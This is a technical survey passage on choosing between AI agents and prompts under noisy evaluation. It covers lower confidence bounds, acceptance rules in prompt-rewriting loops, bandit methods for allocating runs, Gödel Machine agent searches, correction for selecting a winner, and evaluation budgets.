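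How much repeats help also depends on the agent. GPT-6 Astra's results in *cua-speedrun* differed between runs on only two of 50 tasks, so repeating the tasks adds little. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test on planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. A small pilot with two or three runs per task can show how much an agent's results vary between runs.

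*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to compare candidates on a single task. If a share q of the variance in single-run scores reflects real differences between candidates, the share for an average of n runs is nq/(1 + (n − 1)q). When q is 0.2, averaging five runs raises the share to 0.56, and averaging 16 runs raises it to 0.8.

A team may also want to stop before finishing a benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed completed results to find how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion about each pair of agents as the full benchmark. The rule for deciding early had to keep errors to 5% and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough.

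On τ-bench, running only the cheapest quarter of the tasks used 11.5% of the full cost, but the selection never covered the benchmark's domains properly. It also led to wrongly rejecting the better agent in both comparisons where the true lead exceeded ten points.

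## What do experiments show about selecting this way?

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, directly compared the lower-bound score with the mean for choosing prompts rather than agents. They wrote 20 prompts for each of the benchmarks GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They tested the prompts on three small open models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B), using five random seeds to draw five different subsets each of 50, 100 and 200 questions.

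The best prompt often changed with the subset. For Mistral on MMLU, five subsets of 200 questions each had a different best prompt. For Phi on GSM8K, the rankings from pairs of subsets of that size had an average correlation of 0.91, but only 20% of pairs agreed on the top prompt.

To compare the two rules, the team chose a prompt using the scores on four subsets, then scored it on the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different subset each time, and averaged the results. With λ = 1, the lower bound did better than the mean in six of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, worse in four and equally well in eight. The table gives the ten combinations where the results differed, with standard deviations across the five left-out subsets.

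| Model and benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, chosen by mean | Accuracy, chosen by lower bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 50 | 0.228 ± 0.131 | 0.312 ± 0.125 | +0.084 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 200 | 0.311 ± 0.158 | 0.350 ± 0.138 | +0.039 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 200 | 0.248 ± 0.024 | 0.265 ± 0.009 | +0.017 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 200 | 0.568 ± 0.050 | 0.573 ± 0.053 | +0.005 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 200 | 0.679 ± 0.032 | 0.683 ± 0.035 | +0.004 |
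| Phi, MMLU | 200 | 0.667 ± 0.038 | 0.668 ± 0.029 | +0.001 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 200 | 0.365 ± 0.047 | 0.351 ± 0.048 | −0.014 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 100 | 0.702 ± 0.053 | 0.686 ± 0.061 | −0.016 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 100 | 0.294 ± 0.084 | 0.274 ± 0.086 | −0.020 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 100 | 0.608 ± 0.070 | 0.584 ± 0.046 | −0.024 |

The average gain over all 18 combinations is 0.004, and it is about zero without the largest gain. The largest gain, 78 correct answers out of 250 instead of 57, is about one standard error of the difference if the two averages are independent. A fair coin would give six or more wins out of ten 38% of the time.

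The two largest gains come from Qwen on GSM8K, where the results have a standard deviation of 0.158. Drawing 200 questions at random would alone produce one of only about 0.03. Either the rules chose very different prompts for different left-out subsets, or something besides the questions changed between seeds.

Du and colleagues conclude that the lower bound helps most when evaluation is noisy and is safe otherwise, but their results give this little support. With 50 questions, the smallest and noisiest subsets, the lower bound won once and tied five times. With 100 it lost three times and tied three. Five of its six wins came with 200 questions, and three of those five were by 0.005 or less. It also didn't make results steadier. Among the 11 combinations where the two rules' results differed in any way, the spread across subsets was smaller with the lower bound in five and larger in six.

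The experiment also represents repeated agent runs poorly. The models always took the most probable token, so a prompt's score varied because the questions changed, not because the model answered the same question differently. All 20 prompts were scored on the same subset of questions each time, so a hard subset lowered every score. The penalty counted that shared variation against each prompt. Taking paired differences between prompts would have removed most of it.

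### Requiring evidence before each change

A lower bound can also decide whether a new candidate replaces the current agent. Hu and Tang tested several rules for that decision in the loops described earlier, where a model rewrites its own instructions and a small selection set badly inflates the final score.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and statistical tests before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and two classification tasks, TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they seek, and Banking77, which sorts messages from bank customers. In each of 20 generations, the model received four of its failures and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The failures came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the measurement. The researchers ran each selection rule eight times in each of four settings.

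The baseline rule, keep-if-better, accepts the top-scoring rewrite whenever it beats the incumbent. The other three ask for more:

- **Fixed-level test.** McNemar's test counts only the items that one version gets right and the other wrong. The rewrite passes if a fair coin would favour it that strongly at most 5% of the time.
- **Confirmation.** The loop picks the best rewrite on half the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
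- **Calibrated threshold.** The loop estimates each rewrite's true gain by shrinkage, with a prior from an earlier pilot, and accepts the best one if its estimated and measured gains are both positive.

The table gives the held-out gain over the starting instructions, in percentage points, with 16 selection items.

| Setting | Keep-if-better | Fixed-level test | Confirmation | Calibrated threshold |
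|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

With 16 items, using the fixed-level test instead of keep-if-better lowered the TREC score by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. A rewrite with no losses needs five wins to pass the test, so it must lead by at least 31 points. In 32 runs, the test accepted three changes, none of them harmful. Keep-if-better accepted 69, of which 19 were harmful, but it still finished well ahead on TREC because the good changes outweighed the bad ones. With 64 items, the test's disadvantage on TREC fell to 3.9 and 6.2 points.

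Requiring a positive lower bound on the paired gain is similar to the fixed-level test but somewhat looser. At λ = 1.645, three wins and no losses in 16 items are enough to pass, a lead of 19 points. Such a bound would therefore probably do less harm than the fixed-level test.

Neither the calibrated threshold nor confirmation beat keep-if-better. Pooled over the four settings, the calibrated threshold finished 2.1 points behind, with a 95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead, so a worthwhile average improvement is unlikely. It did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run. Confirmation finished 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2.

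### Why caution cost so much

A fixed multiplier demands the same strength of evidence whether most proposals are good or bad. Let μ be the average true gain of a proposed change, τ the standard deviation of those true gains, and SE the standard error of a measured gain. If the errors are independent and everything is normal, the shrunken gain is positive exactly when

measured gain > −μ · SE²/τ²

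In the pilot for the smaller model on TREC, the first generation of rewrites improved accuracy by 5.6 points on average, with τ = 8.6. Later rewrites lowered it by 9.4 points on average, with τ = 7.1. If SE is 8 points, the formula accepts a first-generation rewrite that measures up to 4.8 points worse than the incumbent, but requires a later one to lead by 11.9 points. A lower bound at λ = 1.645 requires a lead of 13.2 points in both cases, which is about right for the later rewrites but much too strict for the first generation. With keep-if-better, the first generation contributed 38% to 54% of the final improvement on TREC.

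The calibrated threshold adjusts for this and still didn't win. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set already makes keep-if-better conservative, an effect they call lock-in. A rewrite that wins partly by luck keeps its lucky score, which every later rewrite must beat.

For example, suppose an incumbent truly solves half of such problems but solved 10 of the 16 selection items. A challenger that truly solves 60% will beat that score only 33% of the time, if its luck is independent of the incumbent's. Against a typical score of 8, it would succeed 72% of the time. An explicit penalty then adds to the one the loop already applies.

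Some measurements fit this account. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first generation had measured gains 9.1 points too high, close to the 9.0 that the team's model of selection noise predicts. When the incumbent had itself won on those items, the measured gains of accepted changes were 5.2 points too high, while the model, which assumes fresh items, predicts 9.7. But the team did not isolate lock-in as the cause. In one setting, they drew new selection items in every generation, which prevents the incumbent from keeping its lucky score, and the final gain did not rise, though this check had only three runs.

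How much lock-in affects agent selection depends on the procedure. It will occur if a team compares every challenger with an old incumbent score. If the team reruns the incumbent each time, as Tian and colleagues did after each promotion, the incumbent no longer benefits from luck in earlier runs, though it can still benefit from luck in the choice of tasks.

### Single decisions on fresh items

Stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang looked at one decision at a time. They took rewrites from earlier runs, drew new items for each decision, and measured how each decision changed accuracy on other items. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

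| Rule | 16 items | 32 items | 64 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | −0.47 | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| Fixed-level test | +0.06 | +0.20 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| Confirmation | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.55 |
| Calibrated threshold | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.52 | +0.66 |

With 16 items, keep-if-better did harm on average, while the fixed-level test did not. By 128 items, the two performed equally. The calibrated threshold had the highest average at every size, although its averages cover six settings and the others cover seven. In the settings they share, its advantage over keep-if-better fell from 0.77 points with 16 items to 0.08 with 128.

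The calibrated threshold helped by accepting fewer changes, not by recognising better ones. With 16 items, keep-if-better accepted a change in 44% of decisions and the calibrated threshold in 8%. The share of accepted changes that were harmful was almost the same, 58% for keep-if-better and 59% for the threshold.

The prior also has to match the task. When the team took the prior from the other model on the same task, the threshold still did at least as well as the fixed-level test. With a prior from a different task, the threshold protected against the losses of keep-if-better but did no better than the fixed-level test.

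### More items or more candidates

On TREC, using more selection items helped more than any of the stricter rules did. Going from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from keep-if-better from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. On GSM8K, the gain did not grow reliably with more items.

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used programs for improving prompts, both of which select prompts by their score on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them, so its task resembles choosing among K agents. On TREC, its choice raised the held-out score by 5.8 points with 16 validation items and by 11.4 with 256, and the larger set gave the better result in all five pairs of runs.

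GEPA keeps generating new prompts, so it can try more of them when it uses fewer evaluations on each. With the same total number of evaluations, it produced 91 candidates using 16 validation items and only 9 using 256. On TREC, the validation scores implied gains of 45.0 points with 16 items and 17.0 with 256, but the held-out gains were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. A prompt with a badly inflated score can therefore still be a good choice if the noisier measurement allowed a wider search.

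None of these experiments used agents, and the models answered each item once, nearly deterministically. Hu and Tang say they did not examine agent or coding tasks.

### When stricter acceptance pays

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for stricter acceptance, also with small Qwen2.5 models. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the acceptance rule kept or rejected it based on results from 40 problems. Shawn then measured the real effect on 120 other problems that the rule never used.

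The method treats the comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each problem that only the challenger solves, and halves it for each that only the incumbent solves. The challenger replaces the incumbent if the stake reaches 20. If the challenger is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every problem. The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a long run can still accept several useless changes.

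In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would bring a large, known gain. On GSM8K, keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the 120 problems. The betting test accepted only the removal of the planted instruction.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion model, the betting test gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54. Keep-if-better's standard deviation across five runs was 30, so Shawn treats the gap as within noise and stresses the betting test's steadier results. The betting test also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it can stop early. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well on accuracy.

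The other experiment is closer to rerunning an agent. The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, and there was no planted improvement. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while the betting test and the ordinary paired test each accepted fewer than one. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, keep-if-better lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across three runs. The loss was 3.1 ± 7.0 points for the 1.5-billion model, and there was none for the 3-billion model.

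Three runs are too few to establish the loss even for the smallest model. The count of "false" changes also includes harmless ones, because it covers any edit that did not raise the measured accuracy. For the largest model, every accepted change was false in this sense, yet accuracy stayed the same. When Hu and Tang looked for a similar decline on Banking77 in their main study, keep-if-better finished 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7.

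The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the available gains differed in size. The betting test requires at least eight more wins than losses. That is a lead of 20 points with 40 problems, which a 57-point fix easily exceeds, but 50 points with 16 items, which almost no real improvement reaches. The gains on TREC also came in several steps, and a strict rule can accept the large first gain but miss the later ones. In an exploratory trial with 64 items, a variant of the betting test accepted just one change in each of three runs and gained 16.0 points on average, against 17.8 for keep-if-better.

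Shawn found the same trade-off with a milder planted fault, which lowered the score by about 18 points. Keep-if-better recovered all 18, although 17% of its accepted changes were harmful. The betting test recovered 14 and accepted no false changes. Strict acceptance loses little accuracy when real gains are large compared with the noise, and it avoids needless changes when there are no gains to find. It loses the most when progress consists of many small improvements.

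### Bounds in other kinds of search

Genetic algorithms make a similar choice in every generation, when they keep the best members of a population and replace the others. *LUCIE* (Lecarpentier, Templier and colleagues, 2022) uses confidence bounds to decide which members to evaluate again. The algorithm provisionally divides the population by average score into a top group and the rest. It then retests the member of the top group with the lowest lower bound and the member of the rest with the highest upper bound, since these two are most likely to be in the wrong group. It stops when the bounds separate the groups or the budget runs out.

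The experiments compared this method with evaluating each member once and with evaluating each one ten times. One task was to find a string of ten ones, where a string's score is the number of ones it contains. Without noise, evaluating once was fastest. When the noise was as large as the highest possible score, or twice as large, this method did best. Experiments with small neural networks that control simulated machines showed a similar pattern.

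These results support using bounds to guide testing, but not ranking by a lower bound. When testing stops, the algorithm keeps the members with the highest *average* scores. Lecarpentier and colleagues did not test a version that keeps those with the highest lower bounds.

Go programs choose their final move by a lower confidence bound. They explore many continuations, return more often to promising moves, and estimate each move's chance of winning. The release notes for version 0.17 of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, list lower confidence bounds as an improvement to move selection but give no match results. In a forum thread, *KataGo Parameters* (2023), a user recalls that the corresponding setting in KataGo, another Go program, raised its rating in internal tests, but cites no figures.

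Even a large measured benefit in Go would be weak evidence against ranking agents by their means. Programs of this type had usually played the move they had visited most, so the lower bound replaced a visit count rather than an average. Visit counts also vary enormously between moves, whereas a team can give every agent the same number of runs.

A lower confidence bound cannot correct a mistake that repeats in every evaluation. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared KataGo with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. In one position, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search. The losing moves kept high lower bounds because more searching reduced the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. An agent whose tests accept faulty work would keep a high lower bound for the same reason.

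*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower bound as a filter. A language model writes rules for restocking a shop, and the system replays each rule on past demand. A rule qualifies if the lower bound on its saving over a trusted baseline exceeds an allowance for how much future demand may differ from the past. The system then picks the qualifying rule with the highest upper bound.

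In the basic version, every rule has the same number of replays and the same margin, so the rule with the highest average also has the highest upper bound. The lower bound is therefore used only to determine which rules are eligible, and the eligible rule with the highest average is chosen. The system beat standard restocking rules in 83% of comparisons on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data. These figures are for the whole system, including a specially trained model, so we can't tell from them how much the filter contributed.

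### The missing test on repeated agent runs

None of these studies ran several agents repeatedly, chose one by the mean and one by the lower bound, and compared the two choices on new runs. Large records of repeated runs would allow this comparison without new experiments. For example, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka collected 52 runs of each agent. An evaluator could draw three or five runs per agent many times, apply both rules to each draw, and score the choices on the remaining runs.

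An evaluator can apply Du and colleagues' method on a small scale to the *Accelerate Bench* scores from the first section. The evaluator leaves out one of the three rounds, chooses among the three agents using the other two, and scores the choice on the round left out. With two runs and λ = 1, the lower-bound score is the lower of the two results, because the standard error is half the distance between them.

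| Round left out | Chosen by mean | Its score | Chosen by lower bound | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.23 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.23 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.07 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.78 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.84 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.70 |
| Average | | 20.71 | | 20.24 |

Selecting by the mean scored 0.47 points higher, but the rules disagreed in only two rounds, and most of the gap comes from Flash's one unusually good result. A useful test would need many more runs and agents that really differ in how much their scores vary. With equal run counts and normally distributed scores, the penalty could improve on the mean only if the agents differ in this way.

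## How should further runs be spent, and how should the winner be reported?

An evaluator can usually wait for the first results before deciding which candidates to run again. The lower-bound score is a poor basis for that decision because it ranks candidates with few runs low, so using it would tend to leave them poorly tested.

Suppose an incumbent has run so often that the evaluator knows its true mean, 0.60. A new candidate has a true mean of 0.70, and its scores on single runs have a known standard deviation of 0.15. After the new candidate has run once, the next run goes to whichever agent scores higher. The table shows how often the new candidate, though better, does not get that run.

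| Score used to choose the next run | New candidate gets no second run |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, λ = 1.645 | 84% |
| Lower bound, λ = 1 | 63% |
| Mean | 25% |
| Upper bound (mean plus one standard error) | 5% |
| Upper bound (mean plus 1.645 standard errors) | 1% |

If the lower bound or the mean decides which candidate to run next, a new candidate's unlucky start is never corrected, because all later runs go to the incumbent. The lower bound also favors candidates it has already chosen, since each extra run tends to raise a candidate's bound by shrinking its standard error, making it more likely to be chosen again.

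### Dropping the losers in rounds

The simplest alternative gives every candidate the same few runs, drops the worst, and divides the next batch of runs among the rest. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a version called successive rejects, which removes the candidate with the lowest mean after each round. With N runs in total, its expected regret falls roughly as

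exp(−c · N/(H · ln K)), where H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²

Here c is a constant, Δᵢ is how far candidate i falls short of the best, and the sum covers all candidates except the best. If four rivals trail by 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, H is 3,025, and the closest rival accounts for 2,500 of that. Most of the runs should go to the top two candidates, because they are the hardest to separate.

Sequential halving drops half the candidates after each round. Suppose there are 16 candidates and 192 runs, and the best leads 15 equal rivals by half a standard deviation. Each round uses 48 runs, and each cut uses only that round's scores.

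| Round | Candidates left | Runs of each | Chance that the best survives the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 87% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 96% |

The best candidate wins about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% when all 16 candidates get 12 runs each and the highest mean wins. The first cut is the riskiest because it relies on three runs.

Successive elimination drops a candidate once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's, rather than on a fixed schedule. This is a sound use of a lower bound, because the leader's lower bound determines which candidates can safely be dropped. The intervals must be wide enough to allow for repeated checking.

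Stephenson and colleagues point out that successive rejects and sequential halving need to know the total number of runs in advance, which is awkward when some runs take much longer than others. They also note that gap-based exploration, which favours candidates close to the leader, can use runs needlessly. If several agents win every game, it keeps testing them to find the "one true" best, although any of them would be an equally good choice.

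### Upper bounds and Thompson sampling

An upper-bound rule gives the next run to the candidate whose mean score plus a margin is highest. The margin shrinks as a candidate gets more runs, so a candidate can be chosen because it scored well or because it has had few runs. In the version called UCB-E, the margin is √(a/n), where n is the candidate's number of runs and a controls how much the rule explores. Stephenson and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on a, and that its best value is usually unknown.

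Many upper-bound rules come from problems in which every run counts, such as showing adverts to real customers. In testing, only the final choice matters. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the lower the guaranteed limit on a rule's losses while sampling, the more it can lose on its final recommendation. A rule that rarely runs the weaker candidates collects too little data on them to rule them out.

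The final choice after this kind of exploration can still use a lower bound. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) describes an algorithm that explores using upper bounds, then commits to the option with the highest lower bound. This works because exploration has usually run the best option so often that its margin is tiny.

Thompson sampling explores by drawing a random value for each candidate from the posterior distribution of that candidate's true mean, then running the candidate with the highest draw. Suppose an older agent has passed 30 of 50 runs and a new agent has had few runs or none. With a uniform prior, their chances of being run next are as follows.

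| New agent's record | Chance that it gets the next run | Its 5% Beta quantile |
|---|---|---|
| No runs | 40% | 0.05 |
| One pass | 64% | 0.22 |
| One failure | 17% | 0.03 |
| Five failures | 0.6% | 0.01 |

The older agent's 5% quantile is 0.48, and the new agent would need to pass all of its first four runs to exceed that. If the evaluator always ran the agent with the higher quantile, the new agent would never get its first run. With Thompson sampling, the evaluator would try the new agent soon and quickly give up on it if it kept failing.

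### How early results bias the means

When early scores determine which candidates run again, the ordinary mean becomes biased. Suppose all candidates have a true mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and only those that score above 0.50 on their first run get a second run.

The candidates that stop after one run average 0.42. The others average 0.54 over their two runs, because the lucky first run still counts for half. The average across all candidates is 0.48, which is too low because further runs dilute only the good luck. Comparing the final means would show a gap of 0.12 between two groups of identical candidates. The lower-bound score widens the gap, because the candidates that stopped early also have larger standard errors.

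The second runs alone average 0.50. An evaluator can therefore avoid the bias by giving each finalist the same number of runs in a last round and comparing them only on that round. This discards some data, so it makes most sense when the last round is large.

### The Gödel Machines

Two recent systems for improving coding agents use one rule to choose what to run and another to choose the winner. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) starts from one agent that can edit its own code. Each edit creates a child, so the search grows a family tree of agents. At each step the system either creates another child or tests one agent on one task. It creates a child whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 agents, with fewer than 15 tests each on average.

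The system uses Thompson sampling to choose both an agent to test and a parent for a new child. To choose an agent to test, it uses each agent's own passes and failures. To choose a parent, it pools the results of each agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. As the budget runs out, the system multiplies the counts by a growing factor, which makes the draws less random and concentrates testing on the leading agents.

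When the budget runs out, the system compares a low percentile of each agent's Beta posterior and returns the agent with the highest value. The experiments use the 1st percentile, which is roughly equivalent to λ = 2.33. This severe penalty lowers the leaders' scores less because Thompson sampling has already given them the most tests. It mainly handicaps promising agents created near the end.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps this division of labour and adds AI evaluators that improve during the search. Iacob and colleagues use Thompson sampling to pick an agent, then test it on the kind of task, and the particular task, for which it has the fewest results. They finally choose the agent with the highest 5th percentile among those with at least five results. For tasks with continuous scores, such as designing rewards for a walking robot, they replace the Beta posterior with a Student-t posterior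 for the mean.

Neither paper compares the low percentile with the plain mean for choosing the final agent. The Huxley–Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, two tasks more than the best earlier system (53.3%). The earlier systems picked their final agents by mean score, but they also searched differently, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, the Red Queen system's agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks (23) and its baseline's passed 75.0% (21), but both systems used the low percentile. That paper's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, don't change the rule for choosing the final agent.

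In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) use Thompson sampling in the Huxley–Gödel style but return the agent with the most passes. Over twelve searches with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the returned agents averaged 64.0% on held-out programming tasks from the Polyglot benchmark, up from 57.4% for the starting agent. These results also can't show whether returning the agent with the highest Beta quantile would work better, because every agent attempted the same 64 selection tasks once. With equal numbers of attempts, both rules pick the same agent, apart from ties.

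### Why the winner's bound is not valid

A 95% lower bound for a candidate chosen in advance is too high 5% of the time. If 20 candidates are equally good and their bounds are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The candidate with the highest bound wins, so the winner's bound is also too high 64% of the time.

| Equally good candidates | Winner's 95% bound is too high |
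|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The failure rate is lower when one candidate is clearly ahead, but the evaluator seldom knows that in advance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each bound may be too high only 0.25% of the time, which requires λ = 2.81. All 20 bounds are then correct at the same time in at least 95% of cases, so the winner's bound is too. Unlike the multiplier of 2.80 given earlier for 20 independent candidates, this one also works when the candidates' errors are related, as they are when candidates share tasks.

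Correcting for 20 candidates makes the margin 1.71 times as wide, and returning it to its original width takes 2.9 times as many runs of every candidate. The margin widens more when there are few runs. If each candidate's standard deviation is estimated from its own five runs, the correction raises the t multiplier from 2.13 to 5.60. For an agent that passes all five runs, the correction lowers the exact lower bound on its pass rate from 0.55 to 0.30.

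A Bayesian bound avoids this problem only if its prior is right. Iacob and colleagues note that, under the posterior, the chosen agent's true pass rate has a 95% chance of exceeding the 5th percentile. But that 95% relies on a uniform prior, and versions of the same agent often have similar pass rates. When they do, choosing the agent with the highest quantile favours those that were lucky in their runs. The paper also gives a guarantee for reporting several winners at once, but this guarantee assumes that each winner's bound is still valid after selection.

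### Fresh runs of the winner

The evaluator can avoid correcting for selection by running the chosen candidate again and reporting only the new runs. In the earlier example of 20 equally good candidates with four runs each, a true mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the winner's mean will average 0.593.

Suppose ten fresh runs of the winner average 0.51, again with s = 0.10. The standard error is 0.032 and the t multiplier for ten runs is 1.83, so the lower bound is 0.45. The Bonferroni bound from the original runs is also about 0.45 (0.593 − 2.81 × 0.05 = 0.453), but the fresh runs also give an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance, 0.51, to replace the inflated 0.593.

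Fresh runs also give a tighter lower bound when the winner really is good. If it averages 0.60 in both the selection runs and the fresh runs, its Bonferroni bound is 0.46 and its fresh-run bound is 0.54. Getting a Bonferroni margin as small as the fresh-run margin would take about 24 runs of every candidate, or 480 in all, compared with 90 for the fresh-run method (80 selection runs and ten fresh ones).

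Adding the old runs to the fresh ones brings the bias back. Four old runs averaging 0.593 and ten fresh runs averaging 0.50 combine to 0.527. The evaluator also has to report the fresh result even if it is disappointing. A team that gives its top three candidates ten fresh runs each and reports the best result is selecting again. If the three are equally good, the reported figure will be about 0.027 too high on average.

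Rerunning the winner on the same tasks corrects only for luck between runs, so estimating how well it would do on other work also requires testing it on new tasks.

### Repeated splitting for tuned systems

Sometimes a team wants to report how well a whole tuning process works, including the step that picks a winner. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for this. It starts after tuning has ended, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of test items that the tuning never used:

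1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Use the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
3. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

SIREN gets a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items many times, without repeating the tuning. An item can affect the result through the held-out scores or by changing the weights, and the interval accounts for both.

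The guarantee assumes that the items are independent, the shortlist is fixed, the pool is large, and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer breaks the last condition, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, the coverage of intervals based on picking the top scorer fell to 89.8%, while smooth weights kept coverage between 93.7% and 96.0%.

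Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for eleven language models. On maths questions, after a random search for prompts, the winner's score on the data used to select it averaged 3.06 points above the reference value. SIREN's average error was −0.01 points. However, SIREN's own weighting rule produces the reference value, so the comparison favours SIREN.

The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal, because each was proportional to exp(score/τ) with τ = 1 and the scores lay between 0 and 1. Two prompts that score 0.30 and 0.40 then get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, for a combined score of about 0.35. For a team that will deploy only the better prompt, the relevant score is 0.40. Part of the apparent overstatement in the winner's score is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and the average one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge when they separate estimation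 error from differences between reporting rules. A smaller τ puts more weight on the top candidate but brings the method closer to the abrupt choice that its theory excludes. Fresh runs of a single chosen agent estimate its score more directly.

### Where a search should spend its budget

An automated search uses test results to decide which versions to build on and which one to return. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied these two uses separately. Its searches made about 80 proposals for improving an agent's harness, with 300 tasks available for selection and about 300 others for the final score. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for one of the paper's two search programs, with cost as a share of the cost of testing every proposal on all 300 tasks.

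| Testing during the search | Choice of final version | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last working version | 0.504 | 0% |
| None | Successive halving | 0.678 | 22% |
| Random half of the tasks | By search score | 0.691 | 42% |
| All tasks | By search score | 0.697 | 84% |
| A few shared tasks | Successive halving | 0.708 | 44% |

The last row is the team's own method, EvalAlloc. It tests the first ten versions on all 300 tasks and uses the results to find the most informative tasks. Each later version attempts 60 tasks, 54 of them the same for every version. At the end, successive halving tests the surviving versions on 30, 60, 120 and finally all 300 tasks, reusing results from the search.

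Full testing during the search gained little over testing on half the tasks. Testing only at the end recovered about 90% of the improvement from full testing in this search program but only about 40% in the other, so feedback during the search can matter a lot. When EvalAlloc skipped its final round of testing, its cost fell from 44% to 27% and its score dropped by 0.017. EvalAlloc's saving in cost is much better established than its lead of 0.011 over full testing, which is too small to trust with three searches per benchmark.

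Shared tasks helped for the same reason that pairing does. Luo and colleagues replayed the results of fully tested searches and looked at pairs of versions whose scores differed by at most 0.03. Their scoring model ordered 73% of these pairs correctly with shared informative tasks, compared with 63% when each version had a separate random set of tasks.

A search can also use evaluations to train a predictor of which edits will help. Darzi and colleagues used 86% of their evaluations on one benchmark this way, leaving enough to test only 24 new versions. Thompson sampling tested 176 with the same budget. With GPT-4o, the final agents found using the predictor scored 1.9 points higher on held-out tasks than those found by Thompson sampling (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods finished within 0.1 points of each other.

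Sometimes the money is better spent on extra attempts at the work itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same budget. When the methods had no access to the tasks' tests, a harness revised over five rounds averaged 67.4% across three models, slightly below the original harness at 68.2%. Running the original harness five times and letting the model choose its best answer gave 72.3%. Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, adapting the harness to each game scored 80% higher than repeatedly refining attempts with a fixed harness.
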